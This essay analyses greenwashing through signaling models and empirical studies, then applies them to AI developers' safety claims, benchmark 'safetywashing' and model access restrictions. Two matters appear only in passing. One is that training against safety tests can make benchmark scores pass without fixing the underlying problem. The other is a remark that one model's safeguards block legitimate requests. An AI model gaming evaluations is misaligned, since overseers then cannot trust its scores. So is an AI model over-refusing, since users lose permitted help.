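Suppose the good product is worth 100 to the buyer and the worse one 60. If the fine for a false claim is at least 40, the difference in value, the worse seller doesn't imitate the better one. The better seller charges 40, the worse one charges nothing, and the buyer chooses the good product and comes out 60 ahead. With no fine, both sellers claim to have the good product and the buyer can't tell them apart. Competition then drives both prices to zero, and the buyer gets a product worth 80 on average. With a fine of 30, both sellers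 still make the claim, but the liar has to charge at least 30 to cover the fine. The honest seller charges the same, and the buyer comes out only 50 ahead on average. The buyer therefore does worst when the fine is just too small to deter lying.

Piccolo and colleagues found that the case for having no fine requires competition, because with a single seller the buyer does best when prices reveal quality. Rhodes and Wilson disagree that lies can benefit buyers only under competition, and they give an example with one seller where buyers benefit. In a companion paper, *Deceptive Advertising with Rational Buyers* (2015), Piccolo and colleagues found that the best penalty for buyers is lower than the best penalty for society, because buyers ignore what sellers waste on advertising.

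Without a fine, the better seller earns nothing. That doesn't matter in this model because each seller's quality is fixed, but a company that had to pay for a real program would not fund one in that market. For this reason alone, I don't think the conclusion carries over to responsibility spending.

Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, found that low fines are always worse than none. In their model, two companies each have either a good or a bad product, and the good one costs more to make. A company can signal quality through its price or by paying for a direct claim, such as a label. Without a fine, nobody believes labels, so a company with a good product signals quality with a high price. If its rival has a bad product, buyers choose the bad one because it is cheaper, even though the good product's extra value to them exceeds its extra production cost.

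Suppose buyers value the good product at 100 more than the bad one, it costs 40 more to make, a label costs 10, and each company has an even chance of being good. Without a fine, the average loss compared with the ideal outcome is 30. With a fine of 15, good companies buy labels and buyers believe them, but bad companies cut their prices and still win the sales. The loss rises to 40 because society now pays for the labels too. It doesn't return to 30 until the fine reaches about 32. With a fine of 65 or more, buyers always get the good product when someone sells it, and the loss falls to 10, the cost of the labels. If a label costs between 30 and 70, every fine large enough to have an effect leads to a larger loss than having no fine.

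In this model, no company lies whatever the fine, because prices already reveal quality. Low fines do harm because of how labels interact with price competition. Piccolo and colleagues' case against fines and Rhodes and Wilson's case for tolerating lies also depend on how claims affect prices. These arguments are relevant to a coffee company whose reward is a higher price, but have little relevance to a company that wants the goodwill of regulators or job applicants, who don't pay a price that the claim could inflate.

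Janssen and Roy's point about the cost of honest communication still applies. A responsible company in the running example has 40 left when it separates, so it will drop out if documenting its program costs more than that, no matter how well the penalty deters imitators. Corts's argument about costly investigation and the argument about mandatory certification don't depend on pricing power either.

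### Investors as punishers

Investors can punish a company without a court or regulator by demanding a higher return to hold its shares. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models this penalty for companies that adjust their conduct continuously. Investors in the model can't see how green a company is, so they rely on a rating and accept lower returns from companies with high ratings. If a public controversy shows that a company's rating was wrong, they demand a higher return from it. This penalty grows with the square of the correction to the rating and fades over time.

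A company can raise its rating through publicity or by becoming greener. Publicity works immediately, but its effect fades as the rating agency and controversies correct the rating. Real improvement takes time to show up and then lasts. Suppose these corrections close the gap between the rating and the truth at a rate of 0.5 a year, the company discounts the future at 0.1 a year, and each point of rating saves it 1 a year. Leaving the penalty aside, a point of publicity is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 1.7, and a point of real improvement is worth about 8.3. The company therefore exaggerates only if real improvement costs more than five times as much as publicity. In general, it exaggerates when

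cost of real improvement / cost of publicity > (a + bλ)/δ,

where a is the rate at which the agency corrects the rating, λ is how often controversies occur, b is the average share of the gap that each one reveals, and δ is the discount rate. In Cartellier and colleagues' main calibration, the threshold is 5.7.

The investors' penalty doesn't appear in this condition. A harsher penalty makes companies exaggerate less, but it doesn't determine whether they exaggerate at all. This is probably because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so a very small exaggeration is barely penalized. A flat fine like F would deter small exaggerations too. But ratings contain random errors, so it would also penalize honest companies whose ratings happened to be too high, which is the false-alarm problem again.

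The penalty also shifts effort from publicity to real improvement. This result is more hopeful than the one in the running example, where heavy penalties could drive responsible companies out. Companies in this model can choose any amount of real improvement and can't avoid their investors, so they respond to penalties by adjusting their effort. Investors' taste for green companies encourages both real improvement and exaggeration.

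Cartellier and colleagues find that the penalty works better when journalists and campaigners expose more controversies, since investors punish only what a controversy reveals. More accurate rating agencies reduce exaggeration considerably when investors don't punish it, but add little when they do. Exposure can also backfire, because once a controversy has brought a company's rating closer to the truth, a little new exaggeration again costs the company little, so it steps up its publicity.

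Cartellier and colleagues used scores based on published news from December 2015 to December 2022, and estimated that companies' average environmental communication was positive 98.8% of the time. Companies also communicated more when their ratings fell and less when their ratings rose, as the model predicts. This is only weak evidence of greenwashing, because the data don't show which communication was misleading, and an honest company would also have reason to speak up after its rating fell.

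## Do companies behave as the models predict?

Like customers, researchers can't observe a company's type, but they can compare what companies claim with what they do, or see how claims change when the truth becomes easier to check. The second approach is especially useful because the models predict that imitators will react to easier checking and responsible companies mostly won't. *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020), one of the clearest tests of this kind, uses a British rule on emissions reporting.

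### When silence becomes incriminating

In the model, a company first announces whether it is responsible, and nobody can check the announcement. With probability m, the company then learns a fact about its performance that outsiders can verify, such as its greenhouse gas emissions. It can publish the figure or say that it has none. A responsible company publishes the figure because it proves the company's claim. A profit-driven company with a bad figure pretends not to have one, so buyers who see no figure have to guess whether the company couldn't measure its performance or is hiding the result.

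Suppose half of companies are responsible. A company earns 100 if buyers are sure it is responsible, and nothing if it admits it isn't. If buyers are sure it lied, it loses 50, because they dislike being lied to. This loss is the penalty F, although no court imposes it.

| Chance that a company can measure (m) | Profit-driven companies that claim to be responsible | Chance that a silent claimant is responsible | All companies making the claim |
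|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 33% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 33% | 55% |

When few companies can measure, buyers readily excuse silence, so the two types pool by both making the claim. Above m = 0.5, silence looks suspicious enough that lying would be unprofitable if every profit-driven company did it, so only some of them lie, as in the hybrid equilibrium that moderate penalties produced. Full separation is impossible in this model. If buyers fully believed every claim, they would have no reason to look at the figures, and every profit-driven company would lie.

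In general, pooling ends when m exceeds 1 − (1 − φ)F/(φR). If four companies in five are responsible, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.875, so ending pooling in a trusted industry again requires better evidence. If F is zero, the threshold is 1. Better measurement can therefore stop companies from lying only if buyers dislike liars more than they dislike companies that admit to caring only about profit.

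The model predicts that when more companies can measure their performance, companies will claim less on average, and that the whole drop will come from the profit-driven ones.

### The British emissions rule

In 2013, the British government required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, but only where they could practically obtain the figures. A company that left them out only had to explain why. In 2020, only 75% of the 150 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange clearly disclosed their emissions in their financial reports. Earlier researchers had treated the rule as compulsory disclosure. De Bettignies and colleagues instead treat it as pressure to measure emissions that still left companies an excuse not to disclose them, as in their model.

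The study compared about 1,180 companies in Britain and 15 other European countries from 2005 to 2015. It measured claims with an environmental score from 0 to 100, which the data provider Refinitiv compiles from companies' own reports, websites and filings. It counted the rule as starting in 2011, when the British government's plans became public. From then on, the average score was about 13 points higher than before in the other countries but only 8 points higher in Britain. The gap of about 5 points changed little after adjusting for size, profits, industry and country. It fell to 3.2 points when the study compared each company only with its own past, and to 4.9 when it also gave more weight to companies that resembled those in the other group.

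One would normally expect a reporting rule to increase green reporting, so this surprising result is stronger evidence for the model than an expected one would be. The researchers also found no gap when they tested false start dates of 2007 and 2008 for the rule. The gap was smaller or absent for claims about social matters and governance, which the rule didn't cover.

The result has other possible explanations. Refinitiv ranks companies against one another, so British companies could have fallen in the rankings because others began to report more. France, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland introduced their own environmental rules around that time, but leaving out those countries made little difference. Without companies in the European Union's emissions trading system, however, the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company with its own past.

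British companies might also have claimed less because they were doing less. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) found that reported emissions fell at the affected companies, which counts against this explanation. However, the rule covered only emissions from a company's own activities and the energy it bought. A company could have lowered its reported emissions by buying parts it used to make, just as companies in Wu and colleagues' model concentrate on what outsiders can see.

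To test whether the drop came from profit-driven companies, de Bettignies and colleagues identified them using responses to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a charity that asks companies to report their emissions voluntarily. They classed a British company as responsible if it had answered publicly in at least three of the four years from 2010 to 2013. These frequent reporters had an average score of 53, against 29 for the rest. From 2011, the infrequent reporters fell behind by a further 3.5 to 6.3 points, depending on the method, though the lowest estimate was only marginally significant.

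This fits the prediction, but three of the four years used to sort the companies came after the starting date of 2011. A company that lost interest in the environment in 2012 might have stopped answering the charity and also scored lower with Refinitiv. The sorting could therefore have created part of the gap. Sorting companies by their answers before 2011 would have avoided this.

### Utilities that reported reductions

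The models predict that observers will learn very little from a claim that is easy to make and that nobody checks. In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy set up a voluntary registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas the utilities that stayed out reduced theirs.

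According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), an earlier version of the study covered 550 reports, and in 323 of them the company's emissions had actually gone up. Lyon didn't accuse the companies of lying. The rules let them report on single projects and measure the reduction from a hypothetical baseline. A utility whose emissions grew from 50 to 55 million tons could truthfully report a cut of 1 million tons at one modernized plant.

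This is good evidence that the report did not reliably indicate a utility's total emissions. But it doesn't fit a simple pooling equilibrium, because many utilities didn't join. An observer who knew the full figures should have taken joining as a mildly bad sign.

The participants may also have meant well. They were mostly large utilities with growing demand, and a growing utility can make real improvements while its total emissions rise. Kim and Lyon partly addressed this by looking at carbon intensity, which adjusts for output. They found that joining had no significant effect on it. The program therefore doesn't seem to have made participants cleaner, but some may have joined to get credit for projects they would have done anyway.

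Honest differences in accounting can also make reports disagree. Stanny (2018), in *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions that large American utilities reported voluntarily with those they were required to report. The required figures should have been smaller, but for some companies they were larger. The companies had drawn the boundaries of their operations differently and used different methods, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of deceit.

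It isn't clear how outside pressure affected participation. According to the university's account of the early version, participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups. But the published version reports that pressure from such groups made utilities less likely to join, perhaps because the groups regarded the registry as greenwash. The published finding fits the models better, since a company gains little from a signal that its critics have already dismissed.

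### Funds that signed and did not change

Investment managers could send an even cheaper signal by signing the Principles for Responsible Investment, a United Nations initiative launched in 2006. Signatories pay a small annual fee, agree to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they invest, and report on their progress. By 2020, signatories managed more than $120 trillion. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, followed 448 actively managed American funds from 86 firms for about six quarters before and after the firms signed.

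After signing, the funds took in about 4.9% more new money per quarter, relative to their size, or roughly 30% over six quarters. A $1 billion fund that charged the sample's average fee of about 1% would then earn around $3 million more a year, which is large compared with the cost of signing. Signatories also had little risk of losing the status, because the organization had no minimum requirements until 2018 and expelled nobody until September 2020. In the terms of the earlier models, R was large, k was small and p was close to zero, so profit-driven managers should have signed too.

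The funds' holdings didn't become more responsible on average. Their average ESG score from the rating agency MSCI fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant, and scores from two other raters didn't improve either. Kim and Yoon found no sign that the funds bought better-scoring companies, sold worse ones or improved the companies they already held. The signatories also hadn't been better than other funds before they signed. The only exception was a small improvement among funds that hold many stocks and probably choose them by formula.

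The estimate for MSCI's scores is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average improvement over the whole period. The estimate for the sixth quarter alone is much less precise, and scores could have improved by about 0.2 points, more than a quarter of the usual spread between funds. A well-meaning manager who needed two years to retrain staff would therefore be hard to distinguish from one who never intended to change. Kim and Yoon cite a 2017 survey in which asset managers reported having no ESG training.

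The scores may also miss real improvements. MSCI's fund-level scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of Sustainalytics, another rater, so at least one of them must poorly measure what a sincere manager was trying to improve. Fund managers can also press companies to change in private meetings that leave no public record. The draft concluded that most signatories use their status to attract capital without meaningful follow-through. The published version, *Analyzing Active Fund Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, describes the findings only as consistent with greenwashing and acknowledges that the study may miss some real efforts.

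The inflow is harder to explain than the signing. If investors understood that anyone could sign and that signatories were no better than others, they had no reason to send signatories more money. Perhaps they believed the claim, like the credulous buyers in Boffa and colleagues' model. Or the signature may not have caused the whole inflow, since a firm might sign just as it begins a marketing campaign. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that a better-controlled study of fund ratings found a difference of only about 1.1% a quarter between the best-rated and worst-rated funds.

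Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen (2022) explain in *Catering through transparency* that signatories have had to complete a detailed annual survey about their practices since 2014. They conclude that the resulting reports help clients direct money to the managers with better practices. Some clients may therefore have learned little from the fact that a manager had signed, and more from the reports that followed.

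### Several explanations for the same conduct

A pooling equilibrium requires both sincere and insincere types, so companies that behave alike are not necessarily in one. Kim and Yoon's results could come from a mix of sincere and insincere managers who all signed and changed nothing. They could also come from managers who were all sincere but didn't know how to proceed, or from managers who all wanted only the money.

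The same is true in Kim and Yoon's own model. A signatory that gained money and didn't improve is more likely than the average signatory to be a greenwasher, but the probability that it is one may still be below 50%. For example, suppose 40% of signatories are insincere. Sincere funds raise their scores only 60% of the time, because some efforts fail, and insincere funds raise theirs 40% of the time by luck. Learning that a fund didn't improve should then raise the estimated probability that it is insincere only from 40% to 50%.

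Better checks would help tell these explanations apart. If profit-driven managers had been pooling with sincere ones, some should leave once the organization begins to expel members who don't follow through. If all the managers were sincere but inexperienced, most should stay and improve. The British comparison is therefore more informative about signaling than a snapshot of signatories, although its measure of claims is crude.

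A laboratory experiment can avoid the problem because the experimenter assigns the types. The 2022 experiment on honesty with students in Budapest did this, but those students had no social good to care about. An experiment on responsibility would have to give some participants a real reason to value something like a donation, and then vary whether observers could tell a real donation from a cosmetic one.

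### Certified and uncertified green bonds

If checks can separate real investment from cosmetic investment, a verified signal should earn a larger reward than an unverified one, and the companies that send it should behave better. Green bonds, which companies issue to borrow money for climate-friendly projects, allow a rough test because the issuer can pay an independent party to certify the bond. About two-thirds of the bonds studied in *Green Bonds* (Flammer, 2020) were certified.

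Share prices rose by 0.49% more than expected around the announcement of a green bond, according to the finance writer Swedroe's summary of Flammer's research. Issuers' carbon dioxide emissions later fell by 12.9%. Flammer found that both the market's response and the environmental improvement were statistically significant only for certified bonds. *Corporate Green Bonds* (Flammer, 2021) also reports a stronger response to a company's first green bond, which makes sense if the bond is a signal, because investors learn less from later ones.

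Separation would produce this pattern, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The certified group was twice as large as the uncertified one, so, other things being equal, the standard error of the uncertified estimate would be about 1.4 times as large. An effect of the same size could therefore be statistically significant in the certified group but not in the uncertified one. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing.

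Companies also choose whether to seek certification. A company that already plans to cut its emissions has more reason to pay for a certificate, as signaling models predict. But in that case the certificate identifies companies that were going to cut emissions and doesn't cause the cuts, so requiring every issuer to get one might not lower emissions at all.

Investors may also have been responding to expected profit. Flammer found that issuers' returns on assets and equity rose from the second year after they issued the bond. If the projects paid for themselves, a profit-driven company would have wanted them too, and part of the rise in share prices would reflect expected earnings rather than a reputation for responsibility.

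Later studies disagree about whether emissions fall after companies issue green bonds. *The Carbon Footprint of Green Bonds* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites ElBannan and Löffler (2024), who found a significant decrease, as Flammer did, and Aswani and Rajgopal (2025), who found no evidence of one. It also cites Bhagat and Yoon (2023), who argue that companies use green bonds to hide poor management. Until researchers settle this, the green-bond evidence supports separation only tentatively.

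### Scrutiny and selective disclosure

Companies can also mislead people by publishing only flattering facts. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, 2016) measured this for 4,750 companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. An earlier draft, by Marquis and Toffel, explains the measure with a railroad that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of the railroad's damage, its selective disclosure is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30. A company that publishes everything or nothing scores zero.

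*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) found less selective disclosure among companies that did more environmental damage, especially in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. These companies have the most to hide, but campaigners and journalists also watch them most closely, and the higher risk of detection seems to outweigh the greater temptation to mislead. The paper's summary suggests that disclosure programs could use such findings to tailor their requirements to companies in different countries.

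The result may instead reflect how the study measured damage and disclosure. Many companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions because so many people ask for them, and in steel and cement those emissions cause most of the damage. Suppose a cement company has 20 relevant pollutants and publishes only its greenhouse gases, which do 80% of the harm. Its score is 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75, which makes it look extremely candid. A company that also publishes only its greenhouse gases out of 20 pollutants, but in an industry where they do 10% of the harm, scores −0.05. The researchers controlled for broad industry groups, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

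The damage figures were also estimates, which the research firm Trucost calculated largely from a company's revenue in each of 464 industries and the typical pollution of those industries. The study is therefore better evidence about companies in dirty industries than about companies that are dirtier than their direct competitors. Models of hidden types are mainly about differences between competitors, because outsiders already know that industries such as cement are dirty.

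### Checks that miss individual companies

Scrutiny can increase greenwashing if it raises the value of looking green without making imitators easier to catch. From 2012 to 2014, China expanded a national network of air monitors that published local readings in real time. The monitors showed how polluted a city was, but not which company was responsible. In *Going green or greenwashing?*, Peng, Anderson and colleagues studied listed Chinese companies from 2009 to 2020 and found that greenwashing increased after monitors arrived, and increased more at companies farther from a station. The companies published more about their ESG efforts without performing better.

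The increase in greenwashing is roughly what the detection threshold of (R − k)/R implies. Companies learned from the monitors that the government cared about pollution, so R rose, while the chance of catching any particular company stayed low. The increase gradually disappeared, which could mean that outsiders became better at checking, or that companies had announced plans in good faith and took several years to carry them out.

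Some observers may also be easier to fool than others. *Greenwashing* (2024) used a language model to find positive environmental statements in more than 107,000 calls between American companies and investors from 2007 to 2021. It ranked companies by how often they made such statements and by how many environmental incidents the media reported. Companies that ranked high on both later had more incidents, more enforcement actions and higher emissions, but not more green patents. Rating agencies nevertheless gave them higher environmental ratings. Shareholders seem to have been more skeptical, since a typical increase in the combined measure went with stock returns 0.09 percentage points lower within five days of a call.

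These results fit the idea that experts and ordinary observers interpret the same signal differently, but some of them may be due to the measure used. A company with many incidents one year will probably have many the next, whatever it says about itself. Ratings often rely on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot may score well even if nobody has been deceived about its incidents.

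*Greenwashing* offers an explanation that the signaling models leave out, which is that chief executives may have been protecting themselves at the shareholders' expense. After 2015, chief executives of companies that ranked high on the paper's greenwashing measure were less likely to lose their jobs, and their pay depended less on the share price and more often on environmental performance. If they were protecting themselves, a fine that makes greenwashing unprofitable for the company might not stop it, because the person who chooses what to say doesn't pay the fine.

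## Which AI safety announcements would an insincere developer find too costly to copy?

Like coffee companies, the developers of the most capable AI models gain from seeming responsible, and outsiders find it at least as hard to check whether they are. A responsible developer here is one that values reducing the risks from its models as well as profit. Critics accuse a developer of safety-washing when work it presents as improving safety does little or nothing to improve it. An observer can judge an announcement by asking whether a profit-driven developer would lose more by making it than a responsible one would.

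The reputation reward, R, comes from several audiences. Business customers want a model that won't embarrass them. Some researchers will work only for a developer they trust. Investors want to avoid lawsuits, and regulators may leave a trusted company alone. Rivals are harder to predict, because one that expects a developer to hold back a dangerous model may hold back its own, but may also see a chance to overtake. In that case, being believed costs the developer money.

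### Four ways to pay for a signal

Governments have a similar problem with threats and promises, because a bluffing state can use the same words as a sincere one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies the costs that make such signals believable according to when the sender incurs them and whether their size depends on what the sender does afterward.

| | Same cost whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
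|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI. A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing its models, because breaking the commitment would hurt its reputation. It incurs sunk costs when it builds testing facilities. It incurs installment costs when it agrees to lasting verification, such as accounting for how it uses its chips. It incurs reducible costs when it invests in models whose workings people can interpret, since later benefits may offset the expense.

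These costs don't separate the two types equally well. A sunk cost that is the same for both is like burning money, which left the responsible company with nothing in the earlier example. Reducible costs are more promising. Suppose a developer pays 100 in advance for computing time that it can use only for safety tests. A responsible developer would have run the tests anyway and loses nothing, while a profit-driven one loses the 100. A profit-driven developer may stop paying installment costs once it has the reputation, and Quek notes that such costs sometimes need tied hands to support them.

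Tying hands penalizes only a developer that breaks its word, so it deters insincere promises only if keeping the promise is likely enough to require giving something up. Suppose a promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test earns a reward of 100. One model in five fails, and releasing a failed model would bring in 300. When a model fails, a profit-driven developer can either break the promise and pay the penalty or keep it and lose 300. Its expected loss is therefore at most a fifth of 300, or 60, which is less than the reward, so it makes the promise however large the penalty is. A penalty above 300 would at least make it keep the promise. If half of models failed, an expected penalty above 200 for breaking the promise would be enough to stop the developer from making it.

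Quek tested how believable 1,707 American adults found the four kinds of signal. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that the signal cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
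| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when X could recover it by following through. It didn't help under the other three mechanisms, perhaps because a half-hearted sacrifice suggests weak resolve. The ranking of the four mechanisms is shaky, though, because ratings for costless threats ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even though a cost of zero means the same thing under all of them. The wording alone therefore changed ratings by more than a high cost did for three of the four mechanisms. The experiment also measured only what observers believe, not which senders would choose to bear the cost.

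### Principles and reports

A signal can also be reliable because it is hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator proves that it is agile, because a feeble one couldn't do it, but a harmless frog can have the bright colors of a poisonous one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers convey, intentionally or not, that their technology and methods are good for society. In an earlier model by Rosenstock and O'Connor, players could apologize after cheating each other, and cooperation could evolve if apologies were either costly enough or hard enough to fake.

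Published principles cost little to produce and are easy to fake. Rosenstock argues that they can't signal ethical intent on their own, even if their writers were sincere, because sincerity doesn't determine what the company does when a principle conflicts with revenue. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) makes a similar point about environmental claims. Any company can publish a net-zero pledge or endorse a voluntary framework, but it can't replace its coal boilers without spending money. A principle is more informative when it is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach, because it then constrains the developer.

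Developers also publish long reports on their models' risks, called system cards or model cards. CSET judged that the one OpenAI released with GPT-4 in 2023 was useful to researchers but did less to show the company's commitment to safety. Observers also judged OpenAI by its launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had led competitors to hurry their own products through safety and ethics reviews.

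The effort put into a report used to be some evidence of sincerity. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which is about experts such as lawyers and programmers, points out that AI now lets competent and incompetent providers alike produce a persuasive document at almost no cost. A commitment to pay if the work fails, such as an indemnity, still separates them. Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, ran to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The card's length is no longer much evidence of sincerity, but its contents could be if they include facts that hurt sales or that someone else can check.

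### Safety scores

A developer may get a good safety benchmark score without doing any safety work, even though these scores look harder to fake because anyone with access to a model can rerun the test. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) looked for this problem in 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means a safer result, followed their ranking on capability.

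| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
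| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A profit-driven developer makes its models more capable anyway, so its scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA rise without any extra work on safety, and a high score can't show that it tried to make its models safer. Developers do report such scores. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results on one set of questions from a social bias benchmark as a measure of safety, when those questions serve only as a comparison and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

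A score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that avoids misconceptions may well be safer than one that doesn't, whatever the reason. The low correlations are imprecise, because 26 models is a small sample. The true figure for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anything from about zero to more than 60%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed since. Ren and colleagues suspect that this had already happened to ANLI, an older robustness test that may once have measured something separate from capability but had a correlation of 81.5% by the time of their study.

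The benchmarks at the bottom of the table seem better suited to signaling, because more capable models tend to do worse on them and a developer has to work to improve its score. But that work may just be training for the test. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this objection to the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, which describes running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. If a developer keeps training until the model passes, the released model will pass whether or not the underlying problem is gone. The training may also have fixed the problem, but a sincere or an insincere developer could have produced the score.

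### Safety research

A profit-driven developer will pay for safety research that improves its product, attracts staff or pleases regulators. Ren and colleagues complain that people often count a paper as safety research because a safety team wrote it. They also regard many methods in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily judge themselves, as repackaged work on capabilities. Two test sets that researchers often use for scalable oversight had correlations with capability of 77.7% and 88.8%. Ren and colleagues also present the argument that nobody could supervise systems more capable than people without something like this research. Research can be both necessary for safety and profitable, and funding such research doesn't reveal whether a developer is sincere.

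Some research would be less attractive to an imitator. A developer might publish results that make its own models look bad, or give competitors a method it could have kept to itself. It might devote a large share of its computing power to problems no customer has complained about.

### Warnings that advertise power

A developer that warns that its model is dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. If the publicity is worth more than the trouble the warning causes, the warning has a negative cost, and a profit-driven developer would issue it even if nobody thought better of the company for it.

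Anthropic said that Mythos Preview posed extraordinary risks to cybersecurity and gave it only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing. Two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, says in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company had "played the media like a fiddle". He compares the episode to 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, in an announcement co-written by several people who later founded Anthropic.

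The warning about Mythos Preview had evidence behind it, however. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) thought software makers needed time to prepare. By June the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

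That answers the charge of hype but doesn't establish the developer's motive, since a true warning advertises a model at least as well as an exaggerated one. A warning is evidence of sincerity only if it leads to something the developer would rather avoid, such as stricter regulation or lost sales. Anthropic's decision not to sell the model widely is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than what it said about the model.

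### Holding back a model

In 2022 Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, but didn't release it until another company had released a similar product. CSET counted the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision. But a signal's credibility depends on the loss a company expects when it decides, and before ChatGPT few people expected chatbots to become such a large business. Still, the public knew little about Claude then, so Anthropic had less to gain in reputation, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely.

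Anthropic publicly restricted Mythos Preview, keeping it off general sale for the nine weeks before Fable 5 appeared. A leading model earns much of its money in the first months, before competitors catch up. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits.

The net cost was smaller than these facts suggest. The credits cost Anthropic only the computing power needed to provide them, and the partners who received access included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which any developer would want as customers. Partners also paid $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. That is five times the price of Opus 4.7, a less capable Anthropic model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview* on the website Claude Fast. A profit-driven developer would also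 have worried about being sued if criminals used the model for a major attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that the restriction costs a profit-driven developer 100 in lost sales, but publicity is worth 30, partners pay 20 and the lower risk of lawsuits is worth another 20. The net cost is only 30, so the developer will restrict the model whenever a reputation for safety is worth more than that. An observer who looked only at the lost sales would think the signal cost more than three times as much as it did.

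In Anthropic's defense, it could have sold the model at once with weaker safeguards, since the sales were fairly certain and the lawsuits were not. The safeguards on Fable 5 also seem to have been inconvenient for customers. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, called them "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026). Blocking legitimate requests costs a developer sales every day. But a profit-driven developer might also start with strict safeguards to avoid a scandal at launch and loosen them later.

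Other developers have since done the same. By late April, leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), which describes an article in TIME. As more developers restrict their models, the restrictions become weaker evidence of any one developer's sincerity. They can still do good, just as growers in Wu and colleagues' model benefited when profit-driven companies copied a responsible company's payments.

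### Refusing the Pentagon

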